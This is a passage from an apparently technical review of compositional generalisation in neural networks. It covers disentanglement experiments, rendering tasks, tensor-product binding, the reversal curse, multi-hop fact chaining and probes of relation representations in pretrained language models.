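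But interaction alone doesn't guarantee failure. In one test, the images contained only circles, and training left out circles in a central region. An encoder paired with a decoder designed to encourage disentanglement still gave the correct codes to circles in that region. The same design failed when the images contained both squares and triangles and training left out only the squares in the centre.

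### Random splits and vector codes

Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, split the images at random instead of choosing which combinations to hold out. They trained autoencoders without labels on 10% of the images and froze them. They then fitted linear readouts for each factor, typically using 500 labelled training images, and tested the readouts on the remaining 90% of the images.

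One of their models, the β-VAE, has a penalty of strength β meant to encourage disentanglement. On dSprites, raising β increased the standard disentanglement scores but made the readouts worse on new combinations. In most cases, the best setting was β = 0, which removes the penalty. Readouts often did better on the layers before or after the code than on the code itself.

A third type of autoencoder encoded each image as a message of up to about ten discrete symbols, and its decoder rebuilt the image from the message. With few labels, the decoder's representation of the message supported better generalisation than any layer of the β-VAE. The usual score for the compositionality of such messages didn't predict generalisation well either.

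These results are weaker evidence against disentanglement than they seem. The β penalty also limits how much information the code can hold, so a high β may hurt readouts by discarding details. The random split is also a mild test. In the version of dSprites that Xu and colleagues used, each pairing of a shape with a horizontal position occurs in 1,920 images, so about 192 of them are in the training set. Almost every pair of values appears in training, and only combinations of three or more factors are new. A network that relies on conjunctive features for pairs can therefore do well. The range condition of Montero and colleagues is a harder test because it removes such pairs from training.

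Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replied in *Vector-based Representation is the Key* that the problem was using a single number for each factor. They compared single-number and vector versions of four methods, using the same kind of random split and linear readouts as Xu and colleagues. The table gives their results on 3D Shapes, with accuracy measured on classifying factors in new combinations.

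| Method | DCI, single numbers | DCI, vectors | Accuracy, single numbers | Accuracy, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| SAE | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| VCT | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Vectors improved accuracy for every method, but DCI disentanglement fell for three of the four, so higher disentanglement as DCI measures it can't explain the gain. A plain autoencoder with no pressure to disentangle also improved as its code grew, which suggests that capacity matters a great deal. Repeating each number several times had no effect, though, so the extra dimensions have to carry extra information.

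Yang and colleagues compared runs of each vector method that differed only in their random seeds. Runs with higher disentanglement classified new combinations more accurately. They found no such link for regression, where the readout has to estimate a quantity, so vector codes restore only part of the connection between disentanglement and generalisation.

They also built codes by hand from the true factor values. Mixing the factors with a random invertible matrix reduced DCI from 0.99 to 0.18, but readouts remained nearly perfect. Rescaling and shifting the codes differently for training and test images left DCI at 0.99, but accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.75 and the R² of the regressions fell from 1.00 to 0.46. The shifted codes resemble the encoder failures in *Lost in Latent Space*, where each factor also seemed to have its own code until a new combination of factors shifted that code.

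### Drawing a bump from separate coordinates

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, tested a network that doesn't need an encoder to separate the factors. It receives an x code and a y code on separate input neurons and has to draw a blurred dot, or bump, at that position in an image of N × N pixels. They trained it on positions in a frame around a central square and tested it on positions inside the square. Training includes every x value and every y value, but not the pairs inside the square.

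Liang and colleagues tried several codes, including one neuron per position, a small bump of activity along a row of neurons, and a single number for each coordinate. The main network was a small convolutional decoder with about 315,000 parameters. It failed across most of the central square with every code. It usually drew several bumps, each at a training position that shared the requested x or y.

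The researchers describe this with a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs:

K = κ(x, x′) + κ(y, y′) − κ(x, x′) · κ(y, y′).

Here κ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise, so K is 1 if the inputs share x, y or both. Suppose the image has 5 × 5 positions and training covers the 16 around the edge. The training inputs that share a coordinate with the central position (3, 3) are (3, 1), (3, 5), (1, 3) and (5, 3). A network that averages their images draws four faint bumps at the edges and nothing in the middle. The similarities between the network's actual images broadly followed this pattern.

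In a second check, the network received the requested x with the average of the training codes for y, and then the requested y with the average of the training codes for x. The sum of the two resulting images was close to the network's output for the held-out pair.

That sum has the form f1(x) + f2(y), which Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel theory predicts for any unseen pair. But the correct image isn't a sum. The value of the pixel in column i and row j is

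exp(−(i − x)² / 2s²) · exp(−(j − y)² / 2s²),

where s is the width of the bump. The pixel is bright only if x matches the column and y matches the row.

This makes it harder to describe the failure as re-entanglement. On held-out inputs, the network seems to process x and y independently and add the results, when it should multiply them. The task requires an interaction between the factors, and the network has learned that interaction only for particular pairs.

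### The Jacobian-based score

Liang and colleagues nevertheless argue that later layers mix the factors, and they measure this layer by layer. For a layer with state h, let g_xx be the squared length of the derivative ∂h/∂x, g_yy the squared length of ∂h/∂y, and g_xy the inner product of the two. The factorisation score is

1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|).

The score is 1 if small changes in x and in y move the state at right angles to each other. Averaging over many positions gives the layer's score. The score fell gradually with depth, as did the accuracy of linear probes for x and y. The score fell more sharply in shallow networks that received each coordinate as a single number. The researchers think this is because those networks have to expand two numbers into a whole image in only a few layers.

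The score can't fall below 0.5, because |g_xy| can't exceed the average of g_xx and g_yy. It can be high even when the directions are parallel, if one factor has a much larger effect than the other. For example, if the derivatives point the same way and have lengths 10 and 1, the score is 1 − 10/101, or about 0.90.

More seriously, the score can be 1 when a representation isn't additive. For example, if h = (x cos y, x sin y), changes in x and y always move h at right angles to each other, but a readout that learned x from the first coordinate when y was near zero would give nearly zero when y was near 90 degrees. The four-bump image above would also score about 1, because changing x moves only the top and bottom bumps and changing y moves only the side ones. The score therefore can't distinguish a clean superposition from a correct image, and its decline doesn't by itself explain the superposition.

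Liang and colleagues use the same derivatives to measure how much each layer stretches or compresses the space of positions. Their convolutional networks distorted the central square considerably, but fully connected networks seemed to distort it in the opposite way and also failed.

They also trained a network to draw a handwritten 4 at any angle except those between 160° and 200°. At the missing angles, it drew a faded mixture of the 160° and 200° images, although its internal representations changed smoothly with the angle. This task has only one factor, so entanglement between factors can't be the cause. Such networks may generally superimpose their training images when they have memorised them.

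The bump task is also hard for a more ordinary reason. Pixels in the middle of the central square are blank in every training image, so training only rewards the network for leaving them blank, and separate codes for x and y can't fix this.

### Rendering each factor in the output

Both successful remedies made the network represent each coordinate as a picture with the same layout as the output. One added a single-factor image, or stripe, for every x and every y, which required only 2N images. A vertical stripe shows an x position without specifying y, and the network receives −1 in place of y.

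A network trained on stripes alone drew crosses at the held-out positions, so it had learned to add one stripe to another. When the training data also included a modest number of ordinary bumps from outside the held-out region, the network learned to keep only the intersection. Neurons in the early layers then responded to stripes of positions, and neurons in later layers responded to single positions.

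Adding stripes to the training set greatly reduced the amount of data needed. To place the bump correctly 90% of the time, networks trained only on bumps needed a number of images that grew roughly as N³, where N is the image width in pixels. With stripes added, the number grew in proportion to N, with about 2N stripes and 7N bumps, or about 250 images for a width of 28 pixels. The accuracy measure uses only the most intense pixel, so a cross centred on the right position also counts as correct. But the number of bumps needed to get proper bumps instead of crosses also grew only in proportion to N.

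The other remedy changes the network by giving each x value and each y value its own N × N matrix of learned weights. Extra terms in the training loss push these matrices towards simple patterns. One term favours low rank, so that a few row and column patterns are enough to build each matrix, and another penalises variance along those patterns. With both terms, the matrices developed stripes and the network generalised to the held-out region, even when this was a corner instead of the centre. Without either term, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. The low-rank term helped only slightly by itself, while the variance term helped much more but raised the error on familiar positions.

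These remedies are good evidence that the form of a representation matters, but they don't isolate the effect of disentanglement. Stripes light up pixels that the original training images leave blank. The variance term also favours stripes fairly directly, since a stripe is constant along one direction. In both cases, the experimenters supplied information about how the factors appear in the output, and separate input codes don't contain that information.

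### Entanglement in a later layer

The bump experiments show that separation at one layer doesn't ensure generalisation, so a low entanglement score at a single layer can't predict success unless the rest of the network preserves the separation or uses it correctly. Entanglement may still cause failures elsewhere, because a network can fail for more than one reason.

A defender of the entanglement explanation can reply that the factors were still entangled, but in a later layer. This may be right, but the same reply could be made about every failure. Whenever a model produces a wrong image, the states in some layer differ from those that would have produced the right one, so a researcher who looks for entanglement only after a failure will probably find some. The reply is testable only if researchers choose a measure and a layer in advance and use an intervention that could fail.

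Such an intervention could use the four-part split proposed for the toy experiment. An experimenter would fit h = μ + a(x) + b(y) to a layer's states on the training positions, predict the state for a held-out position, insert it into the network and run the remaining layers. This changes nothing at the input, where the codes are already separate, and at the output it gives a sum of images, which can't be a single bump. If inserting the additive state at an intermediate layer produces a correct bump, the network's own mixing at that layer was harmful, and the reply is right. In a network trained with stripes, the early layers should pass this test.

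If no layer passes, the remaining layers can't turn separate codes into a bump. They might have come to depend on conjunctive features during training, which could reasonably still be called entanglement. To test this, one could train the network on the same images while penalising the non-additive part of one layer. If accuracy on held-out positions didn't improve whichever layer was penalised, the better explanation would be that the network never learned the right way to combine the factors.

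### From images to relations

The warning about later layers also applies to sentences. Even if an encoder represented "in" identically with and without "beside the tree", a decoder could still mix the two phrases. Zheng and Lapata's variance ratio partly avoids this problem because they compute it from the last hidden state before the prediction, after which little processing remains.

Other parts of the image results may not carry over to COGS. In a bump image, x and y jointly determine the same pixels, but a COGS formula gives each relation its own term. Relations in COGS are more like the floor and wall colours, which networks recombined successfully. Yet Zheng and Lapata's toy network failed on many pairs even though each relation had its own label. Coverage may explain the difference, since the floor-and-wall experiment held out only about 6% of the colour pairs and the toy experiment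 held out 90 of 100 pairs. The problem of blank pixels is also mostly absent from COGS, because a model that has to write "in" for a new sentence has written it many times in training.

Sentences also lack an image's fixed list of factors, so an experimenter can't simply reserve a place in the code for each relation and its nouns. Montero and colleagues suggested in 2021 that disentangled codes may need an added mechanism for binding, which joins parts while keeping them independent.

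### Binding roles to fillers

Tensor-product representations are an old proposal for such a mechanism. They describe an object by its roles (such as colour and shape) and the fillers of those roles (such as red and square). With a vector r for each role and f for each filler, the object is

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ,

where ⊗ multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other. If the role vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal, multiplying O by the vector for "shape" returns exactly the filler for shape. Changing the colour has no effect on the result.

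This also bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry about John-as-lover. The product of "lover" and "John" is specific to that pairing, but it contains the same vector for John as the product of "loved" and "John", and the network can recover John from either. Separate conjunctive features for each pairing do not share a vector for John.

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) introduces an attention layer that works directly on these representations. The layer finds stored objects with a given filler in a given role, extracts the filler of another role, transforms it and binds it to a role in the output. For example, to find the shape of the yellow object, it matches "yellow" in the colour role and returns "triangle". Ordinary attention does not restrict which parts of a vector it mixes in this way.

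They tested one TPR-Attention layer on a version of the composition task that replaced images with codes built from the true dSprites factors and an added colour. Training left out large shapes on one side, squares on one side, or red squares. In some tests, both input objects were familiar and only the correct output was a new combination. TPR-Attention had a lower loss on the held-out combinations than one layer of ordinary attention or a small residual network. All three could start from a copy of the reference object, so copying alone doesn't explain the advantage.

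The advantage remained when the codes included an extra part that depended on two factors at once. For shape and colour, this test is less informative than it sounds, because the extra part comes from applying a random array to one-hot codes. If the array's entries are independent, every pairing gets an unrelated vector. A network then can't work out the vector for red squares from the other pairings, and can only copy that vector from an input that already contains it. A lower loss here may therefore reflect better copying or better handling of the remaining factors.

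Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz report their results as loss curves, which don't show how often the output was correct. The layer's design also closely matches the task, which is to remove one filler and insert another, because the layer has operations for extracting and binding fillers. The experiment shows that a network can keep factors separate from input to output and benefit from doing so, at least when the factors are supplied by hand and there is only one layer. To handle the table and the house, a network would have to work out the roles from the words and bind several relations at once, which nobody has yet tested with this layer.

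## Experiments on reversing and chaining stored facts

In the experiments so far, a network's input contained all the information it needed to answer. Language models also answer questions from facts stored in their weights during training, and they can fail to recombine these facts too. Entanglement takes a different form here, because learning one fact can change what the model has stored about another.

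The best-known failure is the reversal curse. A model that has learned "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Part of the reason is the direction of training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a model that reads from left to right learns to predict "Mary Stone" from "Tom Smith", but the sentence doesn't directly train the opposite prediction.

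But this doesn't explain why the model fails to learn a general rule. Large text collections describe many couples in both directions, so a model capable of systematic generalisation could learn how "wife of" relates to "husband of" and apply this to a couple described in only one direction.

### Reversal with and without names

Wang and Sun first tested whether standard Transformers can learn the rule. They made up facts from six pairs of opposite relations and two separate groups of entities. They trained the models on both directions of every fact about the first group but only one direction of each fact about the second, then tested them on the missing direction. Every entity and relation had its own embedding (a learned input vector), so an entity was a single symbol with no spelling.

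The networks learned reversal well under these conditions. Wang and Sun measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. It is 1 if the correct answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Networks with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.81 and 0.98. Depth made no consistent difference, but scores generally rose as the first group grew from 2,500 to 100,000 entities. The published scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the test facts, which probably inflates them slightly.

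Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with each token shared by ten entities. Standard networks now got 0.0% of the reversals right, whatever their depth. The rule hadn't changed, so the names must have caused the failure.

Separate embeddings alone are not enough, though. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer Transformer trained only on forward facts gives every candidate answer to a reversed question the same score, even though each entity has its own embedding. Wang and Sun's networks presumably succeeded because the first group also provided examples of the rule.

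### Inconsistency and interference

Wang and Sun propose two causes. For both, they assume that a Transformer's lower layers, which they call the recognition module, combine the tokens of a name into a representation of the entity, and that later layers use this representation to find the answer.

The first is inconsistency, a mismatch between how the network represents an entity as a subject and as an answer. The network forms its representation of Mary Stone in the lower layers when she is the subject of a sentence, but in the upper layers, just before the prediction, when she is the answer. Next-token training doesn't require the two representations to match, so what the network learns about Mary Stone as an answer may not be available when she is the subject. This is similar to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of separate features for John-as-lover and John-as-loved.

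The second is entanglement, in the sense of interference between updates. Suppose the last layer of the recognition module computes the representations a and b of two people as

a = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σᵢ βᵢvᵢ.

The numbers αᵢ and βᵢ are the activations that the two names produce, and the vectors vᵢ are weights that both people share. If one training step uses both people, the gradient of the loss L for each weight vector is

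∂L/∂vᵢ = αᵢ ∂L/∂a + βᵢ ∂L/∂b.

Gradient descent subtracts η times this gradient from vᵢ, where η is the step size. Multiplying the change in each vᵢ by αᵢ and adding the results gives the earlier formula for the change in a:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The second term is the interference from b. For example, if α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then ‖α‖² is 2 and α·β is 1. With gradients of equal size, the update intended for b moves a by half as much as a's own update does. If the two names activated different units, α·β would be zero and the second term would disappear.

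The derivation treats α and β as fixed and ignores the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. In a real network, the lower layers also change, which alters α and β. Wang and Sun expect these distortions to build up from layer to layer, so interference should be worse in deeper networks and when more names share tokens.

### Predicting concepts instead of tokens

To address inconsistency, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation instead of the next token. The recognition module turns the subject's name into a vector. The semantic module, which consists of the layers above it, uses this vector and the relation to predict a vector for the answer. The training target is the vector that the same recognition module computes for the answer's name, and the loss is lower when the prediction is closer to this target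 than to the vectors of other entities in the batch. Mary Stone's name therefore has the same representation whether she is the subject or the answer.

This model learned reversal from names, but it did much better with few layers. The scores in the table are averages over three runs, presumably of mean reciprocal rank as before.

| Semantic layers for each recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
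|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

More overlap between names also made reversal worse. When 20 entities shared each token instead of 10, the scores of some deeper networks fell almost to zero. Depth alone is probably not the cause, because 18-layer networks did well when each entity had its own embedding. However, those networks also had a different training objective.

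Wang and Sun tried two ways of keeping entities apart. Widening the hidden states from 768 to 1,280 helped only a little. Replacing the last MLP layer of the recognition module with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer has a huge number of hidden units but activates only a few at a time, and in this experiment it effectively gave each name its own embedding. Extra capacity doesn't explain the gain, because the wider two-layer recognition module had almost as many parameters (61.1 million, against 61.4 million for the memory layer).

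Memory layers made no difference to standard token-predicting networks, which still failed. So keeping entities apart helped only after the concept-level objective had dealt with inconsistency.

These results are good evidence that overlapping names make reversal harder, but weaker evidence that the second term in Δa is responsible. Wang and Sun didn't measure α·β. Similar names might also produce finished representations that the later layers can't tell apart, and a memory layer would fix that too. Subtracting the second term from each update without changing the architecture could distinguish the two explanations. If interference during learning is the main problem, reversal should improve about as much as it does with a memory layer.

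Both remedies also rely on a lot of prior knowledge, as Wang and Sun acknowledge. The designer of the JEPA model has to specify where in the network entities are represented. The memory layer works because each name in the experiment belongs to exactly one entity. In ordinary text, "Mary Stone" and "Tom Smith's wife" can be the same person, and a memory layer that stored them separately would make it harder to connect the facts the model has stored about her.

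Wang and Sun also used the two remedies together on arithmetic. A network that has stored that X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z can add the values to get 8, but it then has to get from 8 back to Z to store "Z equals 8". On problems with roughly 400 to 6,500 facts, their network did better than o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models from 2025 that had the facts in their prompts. The network had trained specifically on this kind of problem, and each size had only 20 test problems, so the comparison mainly shows what reversal makes possible.

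### Interference in a pretrained model

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured the overlap that Wang and Sun's study did not. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a pretrained language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 10,000 made-up facts that placed invented locations in real countries, then measured how much its accuracy fell on facts it had known before fine-tuning.

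Some of the invented names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Two intermediate versions replaced one or two tokens of a realistic name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the invented names and those of real cities.

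| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

With a million new facts, the drop was 39 points for realistic names but at most 4 for random identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in both cases, so a simple limit on how many facts it can store doesn't explain the difference.

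Kaplan and colleagues derive a formula much like Wang and Sun's. In their simplified model of memory, learning a new fact changes the scores for an old one in proportion to the inner product of the two subjects' representations. The experiment fits this well, because the overlap before fine-tuning correctly predicts the order of the losses. This is better evidence that updates interfere with each other than the reversal experiments on name overlap, but it concerns forgetting old facts rather than combining them in new ways.

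Another way to limit interference, besides keeping representations apart, is to penalise changes in the model's output probabilities. In a related experiment with real facts, this penalty reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

### Reversal without a unified representation

Other methods can produce correct reversals without Wang and Sun's design changes. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied two training methods that hide words and make a model fill them in. One uses BERT, which can attend to words on both sides of a gap. The other gives Gemma 3, an ordinary left-to-right model, a sentence with gaps followed by the complete sentence, and trains it to predict the complete one.

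On facts about fictional celebrities, the two methods answered 86.4% and 45.0% of reversed questions correctly, while accuracy with ordinary next-token training was close to zero. But if training never hid the entity that answers the reversed question, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where the researchers tried this. The models therefore had to be trained to predict that entity from the rest of the fact.

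Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the activations each model uses to answer a forward question and its reverse, and found that they were far apart. With the left-to-right model, a linear classifier also couldn't tell whether a change in activations was from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

This may be right, but comparing activations on the forward question and its reverse doesn't directly test for inconsistency in Wang and Sun's sense. The two questions have different answers, so the activations just before the answer should differ even in a model that represents each person consistently. A more direct test would compare the model's representation of Mary Stone when she is the subject with its representation of her when she is the answer.

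Ma and colleagues improved reversal by changing only the training data. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 made-up couples. Besides the forward facts, they added sentences that contain no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob". Accuracy on questions like "The wife of Bob is?" rose from about 0% to about 50%. The model never learned reversal when "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the first of these sentences, so making Alice an answer is not enough if the sentence doesn't also involve the relation.

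Accuracy also fell as names got longer, from nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number to 10% when each name had three tokens. This fits Wang and Sun's finding that reversal is easy when each entity is a single symbol. However, longer names are also harder to produce, and Ma and colleagues didn't vary how many tokens the names had in common.

### Chaining two facts

Some questions require two stored facts in sequence. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model must first find the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. John Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts without appearing in the question.

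Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with 2,000 made-up entities, 200 relations and 40,000 facts. Each entity had its own token, so overlapping names can't explain the results. The network was trained on all the facts individually, plus 273,600 chained questions built from 95% of them. The test questions chained the remaining 5%, which the network had only seen individually.

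Standard Transformers with four or eight layers failed completely on these questions. Recurrent-depth networks, which run their hidden states through the same four layers several times, learned to answer them. They needed about 7,000 passes through the training data with two repetitions, and about 2,000 with four. They learned to answer these questions only after becoming nearly perfect on new chains of the practised facts.

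To find out why the standard network failed, Kohli and colleagues applied its output layer to the intermediate hidden states, which shows what each layer would predict. They also used activation patching to check which states affected the answer. In the eight-layer network, the bridge entity became readable by about layer 5 when the facts had appeared in training chains. For other facts, the bridge entity became readable only from layer 7, and the final answer never became readable. They conclude that the network finds the first fact too late for the remaining layers to find the second. A recurrent-depth network can find the second fact on a later pass, using the same layers that found the first.

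In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used almost the same data but also tested chains in which only one of the two facts was unpractised. Their looped network passes its hidden states through four layers twice.

| First fact used in training chains | Second fact used in training chains | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
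| No | Yes | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

The standard network does worse in the third row than in the second. If late retrieval of the first fact were the main problem, it should do better there, so the second fact seems to be the bigger obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the network learns single facts. When "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono" appears by itself, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. The upper layers never learn to find Yoko Ono from an internal representation of John Lennon, which a chained question requires. The researchers also trained only the upper layers on the unpractised single facts, with internal representations as input. This substantially improved accuracy in the last two rows, even though the extra training contained no chains.

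This explanation is close to Wang and Sun's idea of inconsistency. In the standard network, the bridge entity's representation at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the layer 1 representation of the same entity when it appeared in the input. In the looped network, the similarity was 0.81. Reusing the layers seems to make the result of the first step take a form that the same layers can use as input for the second.

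Looping achieves this without requiring a designer to specify where the entity representations are, so it needs less prior knowledge than the JEPA model. It also worked on natural-language questions based on Wikidata, where a looped network scored 79% and 66% on the two kinds of chain with an unpractised second fact.

Large pretrained models may not resolve the steps in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) examined chained questions that Llama 3 answered correctly. For two-step questions, the final answer became readable at the last token around layer 10 on average, but the bridge entity only around layer 12. For four-step questions, the answer became readable at about layer 4, before any of the three bridge entities. The explanation that each step needs the result of the previous one may therefore apply mainly to small networks trained from scratch.

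### When the facts leave the rule open

A network can also fail because its training facts don't determine the rule, however well it represents them. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied this in a model that gives each entity a position and each relation a displacement. Learning that relation r leads from a to b means making the error

x(a) + r − x(b)

as small as possible, where x(a) and x(b) are the positions of the two entities. Following relation x and then relation y should have the same effect as following a third relation, z. The rule is therefore r(z) = r(x) + r(y), but the model has to learn it from facts.

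Suppose positions lie on a line, x moves one unit to the right and y moves two. The correct displacement for z is then 3. But suppose all the training facts about z involve entities that appear in no facts about x or y. For example, z might lead from P, at position 10, to Q, whose position no other fact determines. The model can fit this with z = 3 and Q at 13, or with z = 5 and Q at 15. Both solutions have zero error, but only the first gives the right answer when the model applies z to other entities. A single training fact in which z connects the two ends of a known path, such as 0 to 1 to 3, would force z to be 3.

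Rydel measures how much of the rule remains open as

ρ = ‖ℓ − Pℓ‖ / ‖ℓ‖.

Here ℓ is a vector with weights of +1 for r(x) and r(y), −1 for r(z), and 0 for everything else. P projects ℓ onto the directions that the training facts constrain. If ρ is zero, every solution that fits the facts also satisfies the rule.

In the main experiment on ambiguity, each network learned 16 paths, each consisting of an x step and a y step, and four facts about z involving unrelated entities. Rydel then made two copies of the trained network. One continued training on the same facts, and the other trained on those facts plus one linking fact, which used z to connect the two ends of a known path. Rydel tested the copies on z connections left out of training. The networks were linear, with one, two or three layers, and Rydel repeated the experiment in 200 artificial worlds for each depth.

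| Layers | Held-out accuracy with the linking fact | Held-out accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 2.6% |

These results are from 2,000 passes through the data after the linking fact was introduced. The fact reduced ρ from 0.26 to almost zero. The one-layer networks learned more slowly, but all of them eventually reached at least 90% accuracy. The networks trained on the linking fact in every pass, so the experiment doesn't show that they could learn the rule from a single exposure.

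The control is convincing because both copies started from the same weights and differed only in the extra fact. It also separates ambiguity from entanglement, in the sense of a representation that varies with context. In Rydel's model, z has the same representation in every fact, yet the model applies it wrongly to new entities, so no measure of how much that representation changes between contexts could have revealed the problem.

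In another experiment, networks learned two groups of entities separately, then learned a fact linking them. They eventually answered about 78 to 80 of 80 new questions across the groups correctly, compared with fewer than one without the link. But in most worlds, learning the linking fact made the network temporarily forget at least one earlier fact. This happened even in one-layer networks, where every entity and relation has its own vector. Separate vectors therefore don't fully prevent interference, because facts that share an entity or relation still depend on the same vectors.

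Rydel's results come from linear networks in worlds where relations combine by addition, so they don't show how often ambiguity causes failures in Transformers. Ambiguity is probably not the main problem in Kohli and colleagues' experiments on chained facts, because recurrent-depth networks learned the rule from the same data on which standard networks failed.

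## Relations inside pretrained language models

Most of the networks in the experiments on chained facts started from random weights. It is harder to know which combinations are new to a pretrained model, but pretrained models provide better evidence of whether entanglement matters outside small experiments. Recent studies have examined how these models represent relations and how those representations change with the surrounding text. The models studied all have open weights and 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and they are less capable than the strongest current models.

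In the earlier notation, h = u(r) + v(c) + m(r, c), a shift is regular if a new context c moves every relation r by the same vector, as v does, and irregular if it moves some relations differently from others, as m allows. One correction per context undoes a regular shift, but an irregular shift needs a separate correction for every pair of relation and context.

### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

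Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They drew 1,000 word pairs from WordNet, a lexical database, for each of four relations: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms (more general words) and hyponyms (more specific words). They added 1,000 unrelated pairs and put every pair into three neutral prompts, such as "The word A relates to B". At each layer, they averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a linear probe to classify the relation. In Llama, accuracy at the best layer ranged from 74% for synonyms to 98% for antonyms, compared with 20% for random guessing.

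They then tested the Llama probes on two formats absent from the probes' training data. They also used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features, and picked the 256 features with the largest probe weights for each relation. They added these features to unrelated pairs, or removed them from related ones, and recorded how often the probe's output changed.

| Format | Mean accuracy over layers | Best-layer accuracy | Net switch to the relation after adding features | Correct answers lost after removing features |
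|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 72% | 84% | 72% | 40% |
| "A occurs with B" | 47% | 92% | 48% | 56% |
| "A B" | 55% | 74% | 70% | 53% |

Mean accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on the new template and by 17 on the bare pairs. The best layers still did fairly well, so Diera and Scherp conclude that the relation signal is mostly independent of the prompt and that the drop comes from the readout's calibration.

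This conclusion is only partly convincing. The probe's weights were the same for every format, so its extra errors must come from changes in the activations. The entanglement explanation predicts this, with the probe as the readout. The activations may well still contain the information, but Diera and Scherp don't report fitting a new probe to check.

The best-layer figures are also weaker evidence than they look, because they appear to average the accuracy for each relation at the layer where that relation scored highest. A probe that labelled every pair as antonyms would be 100% accurate on antonyms, so the average could be high even if no single layer's probe classified the pairs well. This could be why the figure went up on an unfamiliar template.

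Some of the shift may come from averaging over tokens. A and B make up a third of the words in "The word A relates to B", half in "A occurs with B" and all in "A B", so the average would change even if the model represented A and B identically in all three. Recentring the activations for each format would show how much of the loss is due to a regular shift.

The patching results partly support Diera and Scherp's conclusions. Removing the chosen features reduced the probe's correct answers more on the new formats than on the original prompts, so the features were still present and the probe still relied on them. Adding the features worked about as well on bare pairs as on the original prompts, but much less well on the new template. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. But Diera and Scherp chose the features by the probe's weights and measured the effect on the probe's answers,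 so these results provide little evidence about what Llama itself uses.

A language model can contain a context-independent representation of a relation but rely on a different one to answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared two ways of selecting attention heads in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Activation patching finds the heads that affect the model's answers, while a similarity analysis finds the heads whose outputs group by relation regardless of format. Across seven relations and three formats (English, French and multiple choice), the two methods picked mostly different heads, though in similar layers. Vectors built from the heads that affect the answers differed sharply between formats for the same relation. A probe that finds a stable representation of a relation may therefore be reading activations that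 contribute little to the answer.

### Regular and irregular shifts

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used short stories that state twelve facts about three entities. In one, a boot was manufactured in Mexico and designed in Jordan, and a radio was manufactured in Japan and designed in Brazil. They numbered the entities and the relations in the order they were introduced, so "Brazil" belongs to entity 2 and relation 2. They then predicted both numbers from the activation at "Brazil" with partial least squares, a kind of linear regression that first reduces the activations to a few directions.

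In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, two to five directions in a middle layer were enough for an almost perfect fit. The activations formed a rough grid when plotted along two of these directions, with the entity number along one axis and the relation number along the other. Dai and colleagues moved an attribute's activation across the grid, and the model favoured that attribute most when the activation was in the correct cell. Distorting activations along the grid's directions lowered accuracy considerably, while distorting them along random directions had little effect.

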